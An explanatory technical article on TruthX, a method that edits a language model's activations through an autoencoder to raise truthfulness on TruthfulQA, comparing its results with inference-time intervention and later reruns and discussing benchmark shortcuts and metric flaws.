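# TruthX: editing a language model's activations in a learned truthful space

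## Hallucination, activations and inference-time intervention

TruthX edits a large language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it answers a question, to try to make the answer true. Zhang, Yu and Feng, of the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, released it as a preprint in February 2024 and presented it that August at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok.

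A language model writes text one piece at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. A likely continuation is often true, but when the model writes something fluent and false, researchers call it a hallucination. Hallucinations can have quite different causes. Zhang and colleagues built TruthX for cases where the model gives a false answer although it can produce or recognise the true one in another setting.

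### The gap between knowing and telling

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap in LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The paper used TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared the accuracy of the model's written answers with that of a simple classifier. The classifier took as input the model's internal activations while the model processed a question with a ready-made answer attached, and labelled that answer true or false. Its accuracy was higher by 40%.

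That figure somewhat overstates the gap. A classifier choosing between two labels would be right half the time by guessing, but a model writing freely would not. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples. The result therefore shows that the model contains information separating true answers from false ones, but not that it had the right answer available and did not output it. *Inside-Out* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by measuring knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, using scores from either the model's internals or its outputs. Across three models, the internal scores still showed more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%.

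Editing a model's activations cannot supply a fact the model never learned, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. For models of that generation, missing knowledge was probably the larger problem on ordinary trivia. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) tested Llama 3 on TriviaQA, a collection of questions from trivia enthusiasts, and found 7,356 questions where the model lacked the knowledge and 842 where it had the knowledge but still answered wrongly. A method like TruthX could therefore address about one error in ten. On Natural Questions, which collects real Google queries, the share was nearer one in nineteen. The proportions look different for much larger and newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encode 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark but still often fail to recall them.

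In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose an easy way to tell the two kinds of error apart, by asking the model the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording brings out the right answer, the knowledge was accessible. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. They re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations with this test, and found that the methods for reducing them work far better on accessible knowledge than on confabulations. Because an eleventh wording might always succeed where ten failed, the confabulation rate is an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible.

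### Activations and modules

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA-7B), which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two modules, so a model with 32 layers has 64. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward module then transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the vector that one part of the model computes for one token.

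Both modules add their outputs to a running total, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's total into probabilities for the next token. Adding another vector along the way changes the input of every later module. This requires access to the model's internals but no retraining.

Each attention module consists of several heads. LLaMA-7B has 32 in each layer, or 1,024 in all. Each head draws on the earlier tokens in its own way and produces a vector of 128 numbers, which the model maps back to full length and adds to the stream.

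### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues used these heads for their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), which is the main point of comparison for TruthX. They first paired each reference answer in TruthfulQA with its question, which gave 5,918 examples labeled true or false. They then ran the model on each example and recorded the activation of every head at the last token.

Inference-Time Intervention then trains one linear probe per head. A probe is a classifier that multiplies the 128 numbers of the head's activation by 128 learned weights, sums the products and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is true. The method trains the probes on four fifths of the examples and checks them on the rest. Many heads give an accuracy near 50%, which is chance, while the best one, in the 14th layer, reaches 83.3%. The method intervenes only on the $K$ most accurate heads.

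For each selected head the researchers need a direction in which to push. The probe's own weights would give one. A simpler choice worked better in their tests: average the head's activations over the true answers, average them over the false answers, and take the vector that points from the second average to the first. During generation ITI adds a multiple of this direction to the head's activation, again for each new token, until the answer is complete:

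$$\hat{z}_h = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h, \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} Q_h\,\hat{z}_h$$

Here $z_h$ is the activation that head $h$ computes in layer $l$, and $\hat{z}_h$ is the same activation after the edit. $Q_h$ maps it back to full length, and the model adds the results from all heads to $x_l$, the vector in the residual stream as it enters the layer. With $z_h$ in place of $\hat{z}_h$ the second equation would describe ordinary attention. The shift has three factors: the direction $\theta_h$, which is zero for heads outside the selection; the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's activations along that direction; and the editing strength $\alpha$, which is the same everywhere. (The formula omits the feed-forward module, which ITI does not edit.)

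For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and a strength of 15. Each selected head therefore moves by fifteen standard deviations, a large shift for that head, though 48 heads are under 5% of the total. They found both numbers by trial because they had no theory of the best values, and a stronger push made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. Within a layer, the added terms sum to one constant vector, so a developer can store it in the model's weights in advance, and the edit adds almost no computation when the model runs. However, because the vector is constant, ITI pushes in the same way for every question and every token.

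In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained several nearly orthogonal probes on each head and combined them into a single direction, giving each successive probe less weight. They took the training activations from random positions in the answer, whereas Li and colleagues had used only the last token.

Both methods edit only attention heads. Li and colleagues wanted to disturb the model as little as possible, and they found that shifting every head gave worse results than shifting the selected ones. Zhang and colleagues thought this restriction too narrow, because interpretability researchers commonly think a model stores facts in its feed-forward modules, whose output these methods never edit directly. This argument is suggestive at best, since a module can store a fact without its output showing whether the sentence being generated is true, and edits to a head still reach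 later feed-forward modules through the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues found better support using TruthX itself, when they measured that activations from feed-forward modules separated true answers from false ones about as well as those from attention modules did.

### TruthfulQA and its scores

All three methods are tested on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its questions span 38 categories, from health and law to superstitions, and some people would answer them falsely because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the largest GPT-3 model of the time answered seven years of bad luck, which is false but common in its training text. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood. To collect questions that provoke such falsehoods, they discarded those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then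 wrote 380 similar questions without that filter. These questions suit a method like TruthX better than trivia would, because a model that has learned a myth was probably trained on the correction too.

Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. Lin and colleagues estimate that careful readers would disagree with 2–6% of these labels, so a difference of one or two percentage points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

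In the multiple-choice task, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each reference answer, given the question, and the model writes no answer of its own. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best answer gets the highest probability. Suppose that for the mirror question, the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the glass breaking and 0.03 to seven years of bad luck. The model fails this question, but would pass if an edit raised the first probability to 0.04. A model that passes 327 of the 817 questions has an MC1 of 40%. With one correct option and four or five incorrect ones, random guessing would score 17–20%.

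TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options can give away the answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. False options are often paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out tends to be correct. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 post from the TruthfulQA team, recommended a new version with two options per question, but judged earlier results likely valid because models scored similarly on both versions. The original MC1 is less exposed to this trick because the model never sees the options side by side. However, ITI and TruthX both learn their directions from reference answers of this kind, so they may pick up patterns of wording along with truth.

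In the generation task, the model writes its own answer. Zhang and colleagues begin their prompt by instructing the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and one of the prompt's six worked examples gives that reply to a question about the square root of a banana. The test counts the reply as true because it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% for truth by giving it to all 817 questions.

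A second score, for informativeness, is meant to catch this. Human graders are expensive, so most researchers use two GPT-3 models fine-tuned with Lin and colleagues' procedure, one to judge truth and the other informativeness. The truth judge agreed with people on 90–96% of answers in the original validation. The judges were less reliable on long answers, and Lin and colleagues report a strong bias towards marking these as informative.

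True\*Info, the main metric in the TruthX paper, multiplies the percentage of a model's answers that are true by the percentage that are informative. If 60% are true and 70% are informative, True\*Info is 42%. The product equals the share of answers that are both only if truth and informativeness are independent. Declining to comment breaks this independence because it counts as true but uninformative. If a model declines half the questions and answers the other half with confident falsehoods, half its answers are true and half are informative, so its True\*Info is 25% even though none of its answers are both.

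In Lin and colleagues' human evaluation, the largest GPT-3 model, given a prompt urging it to be careful, gave true answers 58.1% of the time and informative answers 63.3% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 36.8%, but only 21.4% of the answers were both true and informative. That is the smallest overlap the two rates allow, and it means that practically no answer was both false and uninformative.

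The choice between the two calculations can also change how large an improvement looks. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews a test of DoLa, a method that compares the predictions of different layers, on the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA. With DoLa, truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4% while informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 17.4 points, from 31.7% to 49.1%. Multiplying the two rates instead gives a rise of 9 points, from 43.1% to 52.1%, for the same answers.

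## How TruthX separates truth from meaning and edits activations

TruthX edits activations with an autoencoder, whereas ITI adds a constant vector. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a vector into a smaller code and rebuilds the vector from it. The one in TruthX gives each activation two codes, one for whether the answer is true and one for what the token means. TruthX changes the truth code, keeps the meaning code fixed, and turns the result into a shift of the original activation.

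### Training pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested TruthX on TruthfulQA. They took half of the questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and used three quarters of them for training and the rest for validation. The other half was the test set. They then swapped the halves and trained a second TruthX, so that the two together were tested on all 817 questions.

For each pair of true and false answers to a question, TruthX runs the language model on the question once with each answer and records the output of every attention and feed-forward module. It keeps only the activations of tokens that occur in both answers. For example, one question in the paper is what some people can learn in their sleep. The true answer is that people cannot learn in their sleep, and the false one is that they can learn languages in their sleep. "Learn" and "sleep" occur in both answers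 with the same meaning, but their activations differ because the attention modules have added information from "cannot" in one case and from "can" and "languages" in the other.

With the filter, TruthX raised MC1 from 34.64% to 54.22% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 Meta model tuned for conversation. When the training used every token, MC1 rose only to 41.62%. The filter removes differences between the words themselves but leaves every difference between the two contexts, including differences other than truth.

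### The autoencoder and its losses

The autoencoder has a truthful encoder, a semantic encoder and a decoder. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, each encoder reduces the activation to 2,048 numbers and then to 1,024. The decoder reverses these steps. All three use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. With $t$ for the truthful code and $s$ for the semantic code of an activation $x$, the reconstruction $x'$ is:

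$$t=\mathrm{TruthEnc}(x),\qquad s=\mathrm{SemEnc}(x),\qquad x'=\mathrm{Dec}\big(s+\mathrm{Attn}(s,t)\big)$$

Attn is an attention operation like those in the language model. It compares the semantic code with one or more truthful codes and returns a weighted average of the truthful codes, after passing them through learned matrices. The paper does not say which tokens' truthful codes enter the average. If the average includes only the token's own truthful code, that code's weight must be 1, and the operation reduces to a fixed linear map of $t$.

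TruthX apparently uses one autoencoder for all 64 modules. Each file of trained weights that Zhang and colleagues released for LLaMA-7B is 143 megabytes, which is about the size of a single autoencoder. At four bytes per number, one set of encoders and a decoder of the stated sizes takes up about 126 megabytes, and four 1,024-by-1,024 attention matrices take up the other 17.

Training minimizes the sum of three losses. One is the reconstruction loss, the mean squared error between $x$ and $x'$, which keeps the two codes from omitting information the decoder needs to rebuild $x$.

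The contrastive loss arranges the codes within each space. For a code $c$, a set $S^+$ of codes that should lie near it and a set $S^-$ that should lie far away, it is:

$$\mathrm{CTR}(c,S^+,S^-)=-\log\frac{\sum_{c'\in S^+}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c,c')/\tau)}{\sum_{c'\in S^+\cup S^-}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c,c')/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, and $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose each set holds one code. If both codes have a similarity of 0.7 to $c$, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the near code has a similarity of 0.9 and the far code 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

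Zhang and colleagues apply this formula differently in the two spaces:

$$L_{\text{truth}}=\mathrm{CTR}(t^{+},T^{+},T^{-})+\mathrm{CTR}(t^{-},T^{-},T^{+})$$

$$L_{\text{sem}}=\mathrm{CTR}(s^{+},\{s^{-}\},S^{+}_{\text{rest}})+\mathrm{CTR}(s^{-},\{s^{+}\},S^{-}_{\text{rest}})$$

A superscript plus marks codes from true answers, and a minus marks codes from false ones. $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the sets of all truthful-space codes from true and false answers, and $S^{+}_{\text{rest}}$ and $S^{-}_{\text{rest}}$ are the sets of semantic codes for the other tokens in true and false answers. In the truthful space, the loss pulls all codes from true answers together and pushes them away from codes from false answers, whatever the token. In the semantic space, it pulls together the two codes of the same token, one from a true answer and one from a false answer, and pushes them away from the codes of other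 tokens.

The third loss trains the decoder to handle edited codes. It swaps the truthful codes of a pair and compares each reconstruction with the opposite activation:

$$L_{\text{edit}}=\mathrm{MSE}\big(x^{-},\,\mathrm{Dec}(s^{+}+\mathrm{Attn}(s^{+},t^{-}))\big)+\mathrm{MSE}\big(x^{+},\,\mathrm{Dec}(s^{-}+\mathrm{Attn}(s^{-},t^{+}))\big)$$

In the sleep example, combining the semantic code of "sleep" from the true answer with the truthful code of "sleep" from the false answer should rebuild the activation from the false answer. Because the semantic loss makes the two semantic codes similar, the truthful code has to carry nearly all the differences between the activations, including traces of the word "languages". Averaging over many questions should cancel most incidental differences, but anything that separates true from false answers across the whole training set will remain, even if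 it is something other than truth.

### From a direction to an edit

That average is the truthful direction $\delta$, the mean truthful code of true answers minus the mean truthful code of false ones. While the language model runs, TruthX encodes the current activation, decodes it once with $\delta$ added to the truthful code and once with $\delta$ subtracted, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{Dec}\big(s+\mathrm{Attn}(s,t+\delta)\big)-\mathrm{Dec}\big(s+\mathrm{Attn}(s,t-\delta)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=x+\alpha\Delta$$

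The original activation $x$ stays in the sum, so TruthX never replaces it with an imperfect reconstruction. Errors that both decodings share cancel out.

TruthX edits 10 of the 64 modules. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues classified each validation activation by whether its truthful code was more similar to the mean code of true answers or of false ones, and kept the modules where this was most accurate. Accuracy was highest in layers 10 to 20 and reached about 90% in some modules. They also chose the editing strength $\alpha$ on validation data, using 1.0 for written answers and 4.5 for multiple choice, so the scores on the two tasks come from differently edited models.

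A small example, invented here for illustration, shows what the decoder adds. Suppose first that the decoder is a single matrix $D$ and that the truthful code is simply added to the semantic one. Then

$$\Delta=D(s+t+\delta)-D(s+t-\delta)=2D\delta$$

and the activation has dropped out. The whole autoencoder would amount to one fixed steering vector per module, much as in ITI. Now replace the matrix with a single ReLU unit, let $\delta=1$, and write $u$ for $s+t$. The shift is $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u-1)$:

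| Input $u$ | With $\delta$ added | With $\delta$ subtracted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same $\delta$ now has a full effect, half an effect or none, depending on the input.

Standard attention does not add to this dependence if $\delta$ is added to every truthful code it covers. Adding the same vector to all the codes raises all their attention scores equally, so the weights stay the same and the output shifts by a fixed amount. Which tokens the operation covers therefore matters little for the edit. The dependence comes from the decoder's 2,048 hidden ReLU units, each of which behaves like the one in the table. An activation can weaken a unit's contribution to $\Delta$ or switch it off, but cannot reverse its sign.

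Because of this dependence, TruthX has to run its encoders and decoder at ten modules for every token. By a rough count of multiplications, this adds about 7% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model.

### One direction for every question

In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) object to the idea of a universal truthful direction. They appended a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, averaged Llama-2-7B-Chat's feed-forward activations at layer 13 over the tokens, and drew an arrow from the incorrect average to the correct one. In a two-dimensional projection, some arrows follow the overall trend and others point in other directions. Their method trains a second network to predict a separate direction for each question.

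The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. The two answers to a question differ in wording as well as truth, and the arrow between them reflects both, so the arrows would scatter even if every question shared a common truth component. The plot also shows only the two dimensions in which the activations vary most, and truth may account for little of that variation. Wang and colleagues describe the per-question directions as noisy and project each one onto 10 to 20 dimensions common to the training questions. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the per-question directions raised True\*Info by 0.2 points without this projection and by 13 points with it. This suggests that the questions share a small subspace, with more than one direction but far fewer than one per question.

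Vicidomini (2026) similarly reports that the truth signal lies along a single axis for facts the model has learned and spreads over more dimensions as the model's knowledge decreases. If so, a single direction should work best when the model has already learned the answer, which is the case Zhang and colleagues had in mind.

TruthX also avoids part of the objection, because it fixes $\delta$ but not $\Delta$. Two questions can receive different shifts if they activate different decoder units. Neither paper establishes how different these shifts are. Zhang and colleagues' ablations do not include a linear decoder, which would show directly whether varying the shift helps.

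### Attention and feed-forward modules

TruthX chooses its ten modules from both attention and feed-forward modules, since probes detect truthfulness about equally well in each. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a clear difference between the two kinds when they edited them instead of probing them. Their method also starts from the mean difference between truthful and hallucinated answers, but uses it to adjust the weights of individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons. They tested it on TruthfulQA by checking whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one.

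The most effective edits were mainly to a small number of attention heads. On Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, feed-forward edits had so little effect that Sun and colleagues left them out of the final search, though they kept them for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they tested each kind of edit alone, attention edits gave larger gains on both models. The method can also identify feed-forward neurons, which dominated when the goal was instead to shorten a model's reasoning.

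These results are compatible with equal probing accuracy. A feed-forward module reads a residual stream that attention has already contributed to, so its output can indicate whether an answer is true even if it has little effect on what the model writes. Still, Sun and colleagues edited single neurons and favoured sparse edits, which could miss an effect spread thinly over thousands of neurons. TruthX shifts the whole output of a feed-forward module and would capture such an effect. The paper's ablations don't compare editing ten attention modules with editing ten feed-forward modules, which would settle the question for TruthX. On present evidence, the case for editing feed-forward modules is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

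### Tests of the separation

If the truthful space holds truth and the semantic space does not, only edits along $\delta$ should change how truthful the model is. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which scores 34.64% on MC1 without editing. Reversing $\delta$ lowered the score to 15.54%, slightly worse than random guessing. Random directions in the truthful space gave 35.04% on average, and directions orthogonal to $\delta$ gave 34.88%. These two controls are practically the same, since a random direction in 1,024 dimensions is almost always nearly orthogonal to $\delta$. The gain from editing along $\delta$ therefore depends on the direction and does not come from disturbing the model in general.

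Edits in the semantic space left MC1 at 34.64% with one sign and 34.88% with the other, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that this space holds no information about truth. But the semantic loss draws the codes of true and false answers together, so the average difference between them should be close to zero, and adding it should have little effect. The share of probability on true answers was 51.31% with both signs, the same as without editing. This seems inconsistent with their finding that semantic-space edits raised the perplexity of generated text, unless the two experiments used edits of different sizes. A classifier trained to predict truth from the semantic codes would have been a better test.

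The ablations, in which Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time, show more directly how much the separation contributes:

| Version of TruthX | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 54.22 |
| No editing loss | 45.41 |
| Addition in place of the attention operation | 44.19 |
| No semantic space | 43.70 |
| No contrastive loss | 34.64 |
| Unedited model | 34.64 |

Without the contrastive loss, nothing pushes true and false codes apart, and the edit has no effect. Without a semantic space, TruthX still gains nine points, nearly half of the full improvement, so separating meaning from truth helps a good deal but the edit can work without it. The three middle versions differ by at most 14 questions, too few to rank them. The paper does not report whether each version got its own editing strength, and a strength of 4.5 chosen for the complete method may suit the others badly. Outsiders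 cannot easily check this because Zhang and colleagues released the trained weights and the code for running them but no training code, as Wang and colleagues point out.

A trained TruthX can also work on models closely related to the one it was trained on. The TruthX for Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the MC1 of Vicuna-7B, which other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2, from 36.11% to 49.57%, almost as much as Vicuna's own TruthX did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely determines the truthful space and that later fine-tuning changes it little. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* similarly reports that a direction linked to honesty kept working after further fine-tuning of the model it came from. But the TruthX for one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered the next version's score by four points.

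Transferring TruthX across model families nearly always hurts performance. The TruthX from Llama-2-7B-Chat lowered Mistral-7B's MC1 score from 32.44% to 22.03%, and the one from LLaMA-7B lowered the score of its successor, Llama-2-7B, from 31.82% to 22.52%. There is no reason to expect models that start training separately to use the same coordinates, so these results are not evidence against a truth direction within each model. The TruthX from Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a Chinese model, lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score to 6.24%, far below the 15.54% from reversing $\delta$. A shift with no clear meaning for the model can evidently produce very low scores, so a low MC1 score alone does not show that an edit has targeted truth.

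### Truth or something correlated with it

None of these tests distinguishes truth from a property that usually accompanies it in TruthfulQA. Likelihood is one candidate, but it explains the results poorly. If $\delta$ only marked answers with high probability under the model, shifting activations along it should reinforce the answers already ranked highest and leave MC1 nearly unchanged. Instead, the top answer changed on at least a fifth of the questions.

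A direction away from popular belief would fit better, because most of the false answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions. A direction towards a cautious style would also fit better. With $\delta$ added, Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to write longer answers that deny the premise or say that more research is needed. With $\delta$ subtracted, its answers can be more fanciful than the common myth. When asked about finding a penny and picking it up, the unedited model predicted good luck, while the negatively edited model predicted a trip to "a magical land of pennies and rainbows". When asked what kind of animal it was, the negatively edited model answered that it was a dragon. Zhang and colleagues picked these examples, but the change looks as much like a shift from sober to fanciful writing as from true to false.

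Shen, Sun and colleagues at Renmin University of China give a reason to expect such a mixture. They found that edits that make a model write in a distinctive style often make its answers less correct, and they attribute this to overlap between style and truth directions in certain attention heads. Because of this overlap, an edit for truth can probably change style too.

TruthX needs little data, which fits this suspicion but does not confirm it. With 30 questions for training and 10 for validation, True\*Info reached 63.77%, against 65.78% with all 408. Thirty questions cannot teach the autoencoder much about health, law or superstition, so $\delta$ must capture something simple that most of the answer pairs share. That could be a general sense of truth or a tendency toward denial. Training on pairs matched for length, tone and negation, with the popular answer true in half of them, would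 help distinguish the two.

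## TruthfulQA results and the comparison with inference-time intervention

The main results of Zhang and colleagues are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with two-fold validation on all 817 TruthfulQA questions and two fine-tuned GPT-3 models as judges of the written answers:

| Method | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 31.90 | 34.64 |
| ITI | 32.44 | 34.64 |
| Truth Forest | 54.56 | 36.70 |
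| TruthX | 65.45 | 54.22 |

TruthX doubles True\*Info, and in multiple choice it gets 443 questions right instead of 283. The gain holds across a range of settings. Codes of 64 to 2,048 numbers gave True\*Info scores between 62.72% and 67.33%, and a tenth of the chosen editing strength still gave 51.70%. Editing a single module, however, gave only 35.66%.

### ITI's results in the original paper

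The ITI and Truth Forest rows are Zhang and colleagues' own reruns, for which they used models and outputs that the developers of those methods had published. In their rerun ITI does almost nothing. Li and colleagues had reported much larger gains in written answers, though on other models. The two papers have two models in common, LLaMA-7B and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that Stanford researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions:

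| Model and method | True\*Info, before and after (%) | MC1, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 30.5 → 42.3 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| LLaMA-7B, TruthX | 17.4 → 43.7 | 28.3 → 49.0 |
| Alpaca, ITI | 32.5 → 65.1 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Alpaca, TruthX | 15.3 → 47.1 | 31.8 → 42.2 |

On Alpaca the two methods raise True\*Info by nearly the same amount, and ITI's final score is 18 points higher. The final scores are not really comparable, because the unedited models already differ by 13 and 17 points between the papers, presumably because the prompts or judges differed. Still, these results make TruthX's 33-point lead over ITI in written answers, shown in the first table, much less certain. Its lead in multiple choice is better supported, since ITI's largest MC1 gain in Li and colleagues' tests was 5.6 points, on the chat model Vicuna.

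Some other rows in Zhang and colleagues' comparison do not seem to come from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They list supervised fine-tuning with a True\*Info of 36.10% and an MC1 of 24.20%, the same figures Li and colleagues reported for LLaMA-7B. Fine-tuning lowered LLaMA-7B's MC1 only from 25.7% to 24.20%, but it looks much more harmful when the result is compared with Llama-2-7B-Chat's 34.64%.

The comparison also leaves out few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples from the benchmark into the prompt. Li and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B examples from 5% of TruthfulQA and got a True\*Info of 49.5%, against 43.5% for ITI with the same amount of data. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much of TruthX's gain a developer could get by adding examples to the prompt.

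### Thirteen models

Zhang and colleagues applied TruthX to 13 models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. On average, True\*Info rose from 28.4% to 49.9% and MC1 from 34.3% to 49.0%. The "20%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the True\*Info gain in percentage points, rounded down. The relative increase is about 75%.

The gains fell into two groups. Nine models gained between 24 and 34 points of True\*Info, with Llama-2-7B-Chat gaining the most (33.55). The other four gained less than 9: Mistral-7B (8.17), the base and chat versions of Baichuan2-7B (5.91 and 4.20), and ChatGLM3-6B (2.25). Model family does not explain the difference, since the base version of ChatGLM3-6B gained 30.98.

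The multiple-choice results don't follow the same pattern either. The base version of Baichuan2-7B had the largest MC1 gain, 22.77 points. An editing strength of 1.0 may be too weak for some models' written answers, while 4.5 is enough in multiple choice. The second version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had the highest score before editing, had the smallest gain, 4.17 points.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

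To see whether the edit helps elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues took the TruthX trained on TruthfulQA and ran it on other benchmarks without retraining. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model has to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. FACTOR gives the model the beginning of a text and tests whether it prefers the factually correct continuation to several incorrect ones. The scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent, were:

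| Benchmark | Unedited | ITI | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR, wiki | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

TruthX gains 4.7 points on Natural Questions and about one point or less on everything else. ITI loses 11 to 13 points on FACTOR without helping on TruthfulQA. This does not look like the ITI that Li and colleagues described, which improved LLaMA-7B on all three outside benchmarks they tried: 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 1.5 on TriviaQA and 4.5 on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

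TruthX can also lower accuracy. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, ran it on the base version of Llama-2-7B, using the official code and weights. On FACTOR, accuracy rose from 58.65% to 62.26% on the wiki texts but fell from 72.20% to 63.70% on the news texts. They suspect that TruthX had overfitted to TruthfulQA. Their ITI scores are not a second test of ITI, because they are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, although listed under LLaMA-7B.

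These transfer tests are all multiple choice, and results can differ when a model writes its own answers. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write its answers, ITI lowered True\*Info from 50.36% to 38.07% on Natural Questions and from 55.43% to 46.85% on TriviaQA. Zhang and colleagues did not test TruthX's transfer on written answers.

### Reruns on TruthfulQA

Wang and colleagues also tested TruthX on TruthfulQA, as a competitor to their own method, TruthFlow. Their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat look very different from the original ones:

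| Method | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44.56 | 32.03 |
| ITI | 43.11 | 30.81 |
| TruthX | 49.49 | 31.54 |
| TruthFlow | 54.91 | 34.47 |

TruthX still beats inference-time intervention (ITI) in written answers, but by 6 points instead of 33. In multiple choice, it gets two fewer questions right than the unedited model, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a gain of nearly 20 points.

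The two set-ups differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues used a single split of 408 training and 409 test questions. Their prompt asks for a concise answer and contains no worked examples. GPT-4 judged the written answers because OpenAI had shut down the GPT-3 models that the original judges ran on. Wang and colleagues do not state the editing strength they used for TruthX.

The change of judge may explain part of the difference in True\*Info, since even the unedited model scored 13 points higher than before. It cannot affect MC1, which needs no judge. The split cannot explain much of the MC1 difference either, because the two TruthX scores are almost 23 points apart and the standard error of a score near 50% on 409 questions is about 2.5 points. Any overlap between the test questions and those used to train the released weights should have raised the score.

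The remaining possible causes are the prompt and the editing strength. The prompt made little difference to the unedited model, which scored 32.03% instead of 34.64%, but an edit tuned with one prompt may work less well with another. The strength seems the more likely cause. The original strength was 4.5 for multiple choice and 1.0 for written answers, so using 1.0 for both would make the multiple-choice edit much weaker. Zhang and colleagues report no MC1 score at 1.0, so their results don't show how much this matters. Even so, it is odd that an edit that raised the share of true written answers from 49.39% to 56.23% had no effect on MC1. Running TruthX at 4.5 with the concise prompt would help identify the cause.

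Hu and colleagues used a strength of 4.5 and a prompt with six worked examples, and got an MC1 of 50.67% on the base Llama-2-7B, close to the 49.94% that Zhang and colleagues had reported. The high multiple-choice scores are therefore reproducible with the original settings and weights. Nobody in these comparisons reproduced the training, and the missing training code is one reason Wang and colleagues tested TruthX on only one of their six models.

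Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024:

| Method | True\*Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.0 | 39.1 |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.4 | 41.4 |
| ITI | 69.0 | 41.1 |
| TruthX | 64.9 | 42.8 |

In Liao and colleagues' test on Llama 3, ITI scores four points higher than TruthX on written answers, and few-shot prompting does about as well as TruthX overall. The original 13 models do not include Llama 3, and Liao and colleagues do not explain how they trained TruthX for it. TruthX's small gain could reflect a stronger starting model or a poor reimplementation.

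In all three papers that introduce a new editing method, the new method scores highest. The older methods do much worse than their developers had reported. ITI gains half a point of True\*Info in the TruthX paper, and TruthX gains five points in the TruthFlow paper and three in the paper by Liao and colleagues. Researchers have little incentive to tune a competing method carefully, so each paper probably underestimates the older methods.

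### Answer style

Even a perfect rerun of the experiment would not show what TruthX learns from the half of TruthfulQA it trains on. The test questions are not in its training data, but their answers are phrased in the same ways as the training answers.

The decision tree TurnTrout described has to compare a question's options, but *Judging by the Cover*, a September 2026 paper, describes a shortcut that works on single answers and so could affect MC1 too. The paper's simple classifier uses six features of an answer, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation, without using the question. It told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The most useful feature was an opening negation, which appears in 25% of true answers but only 6% of false ones.

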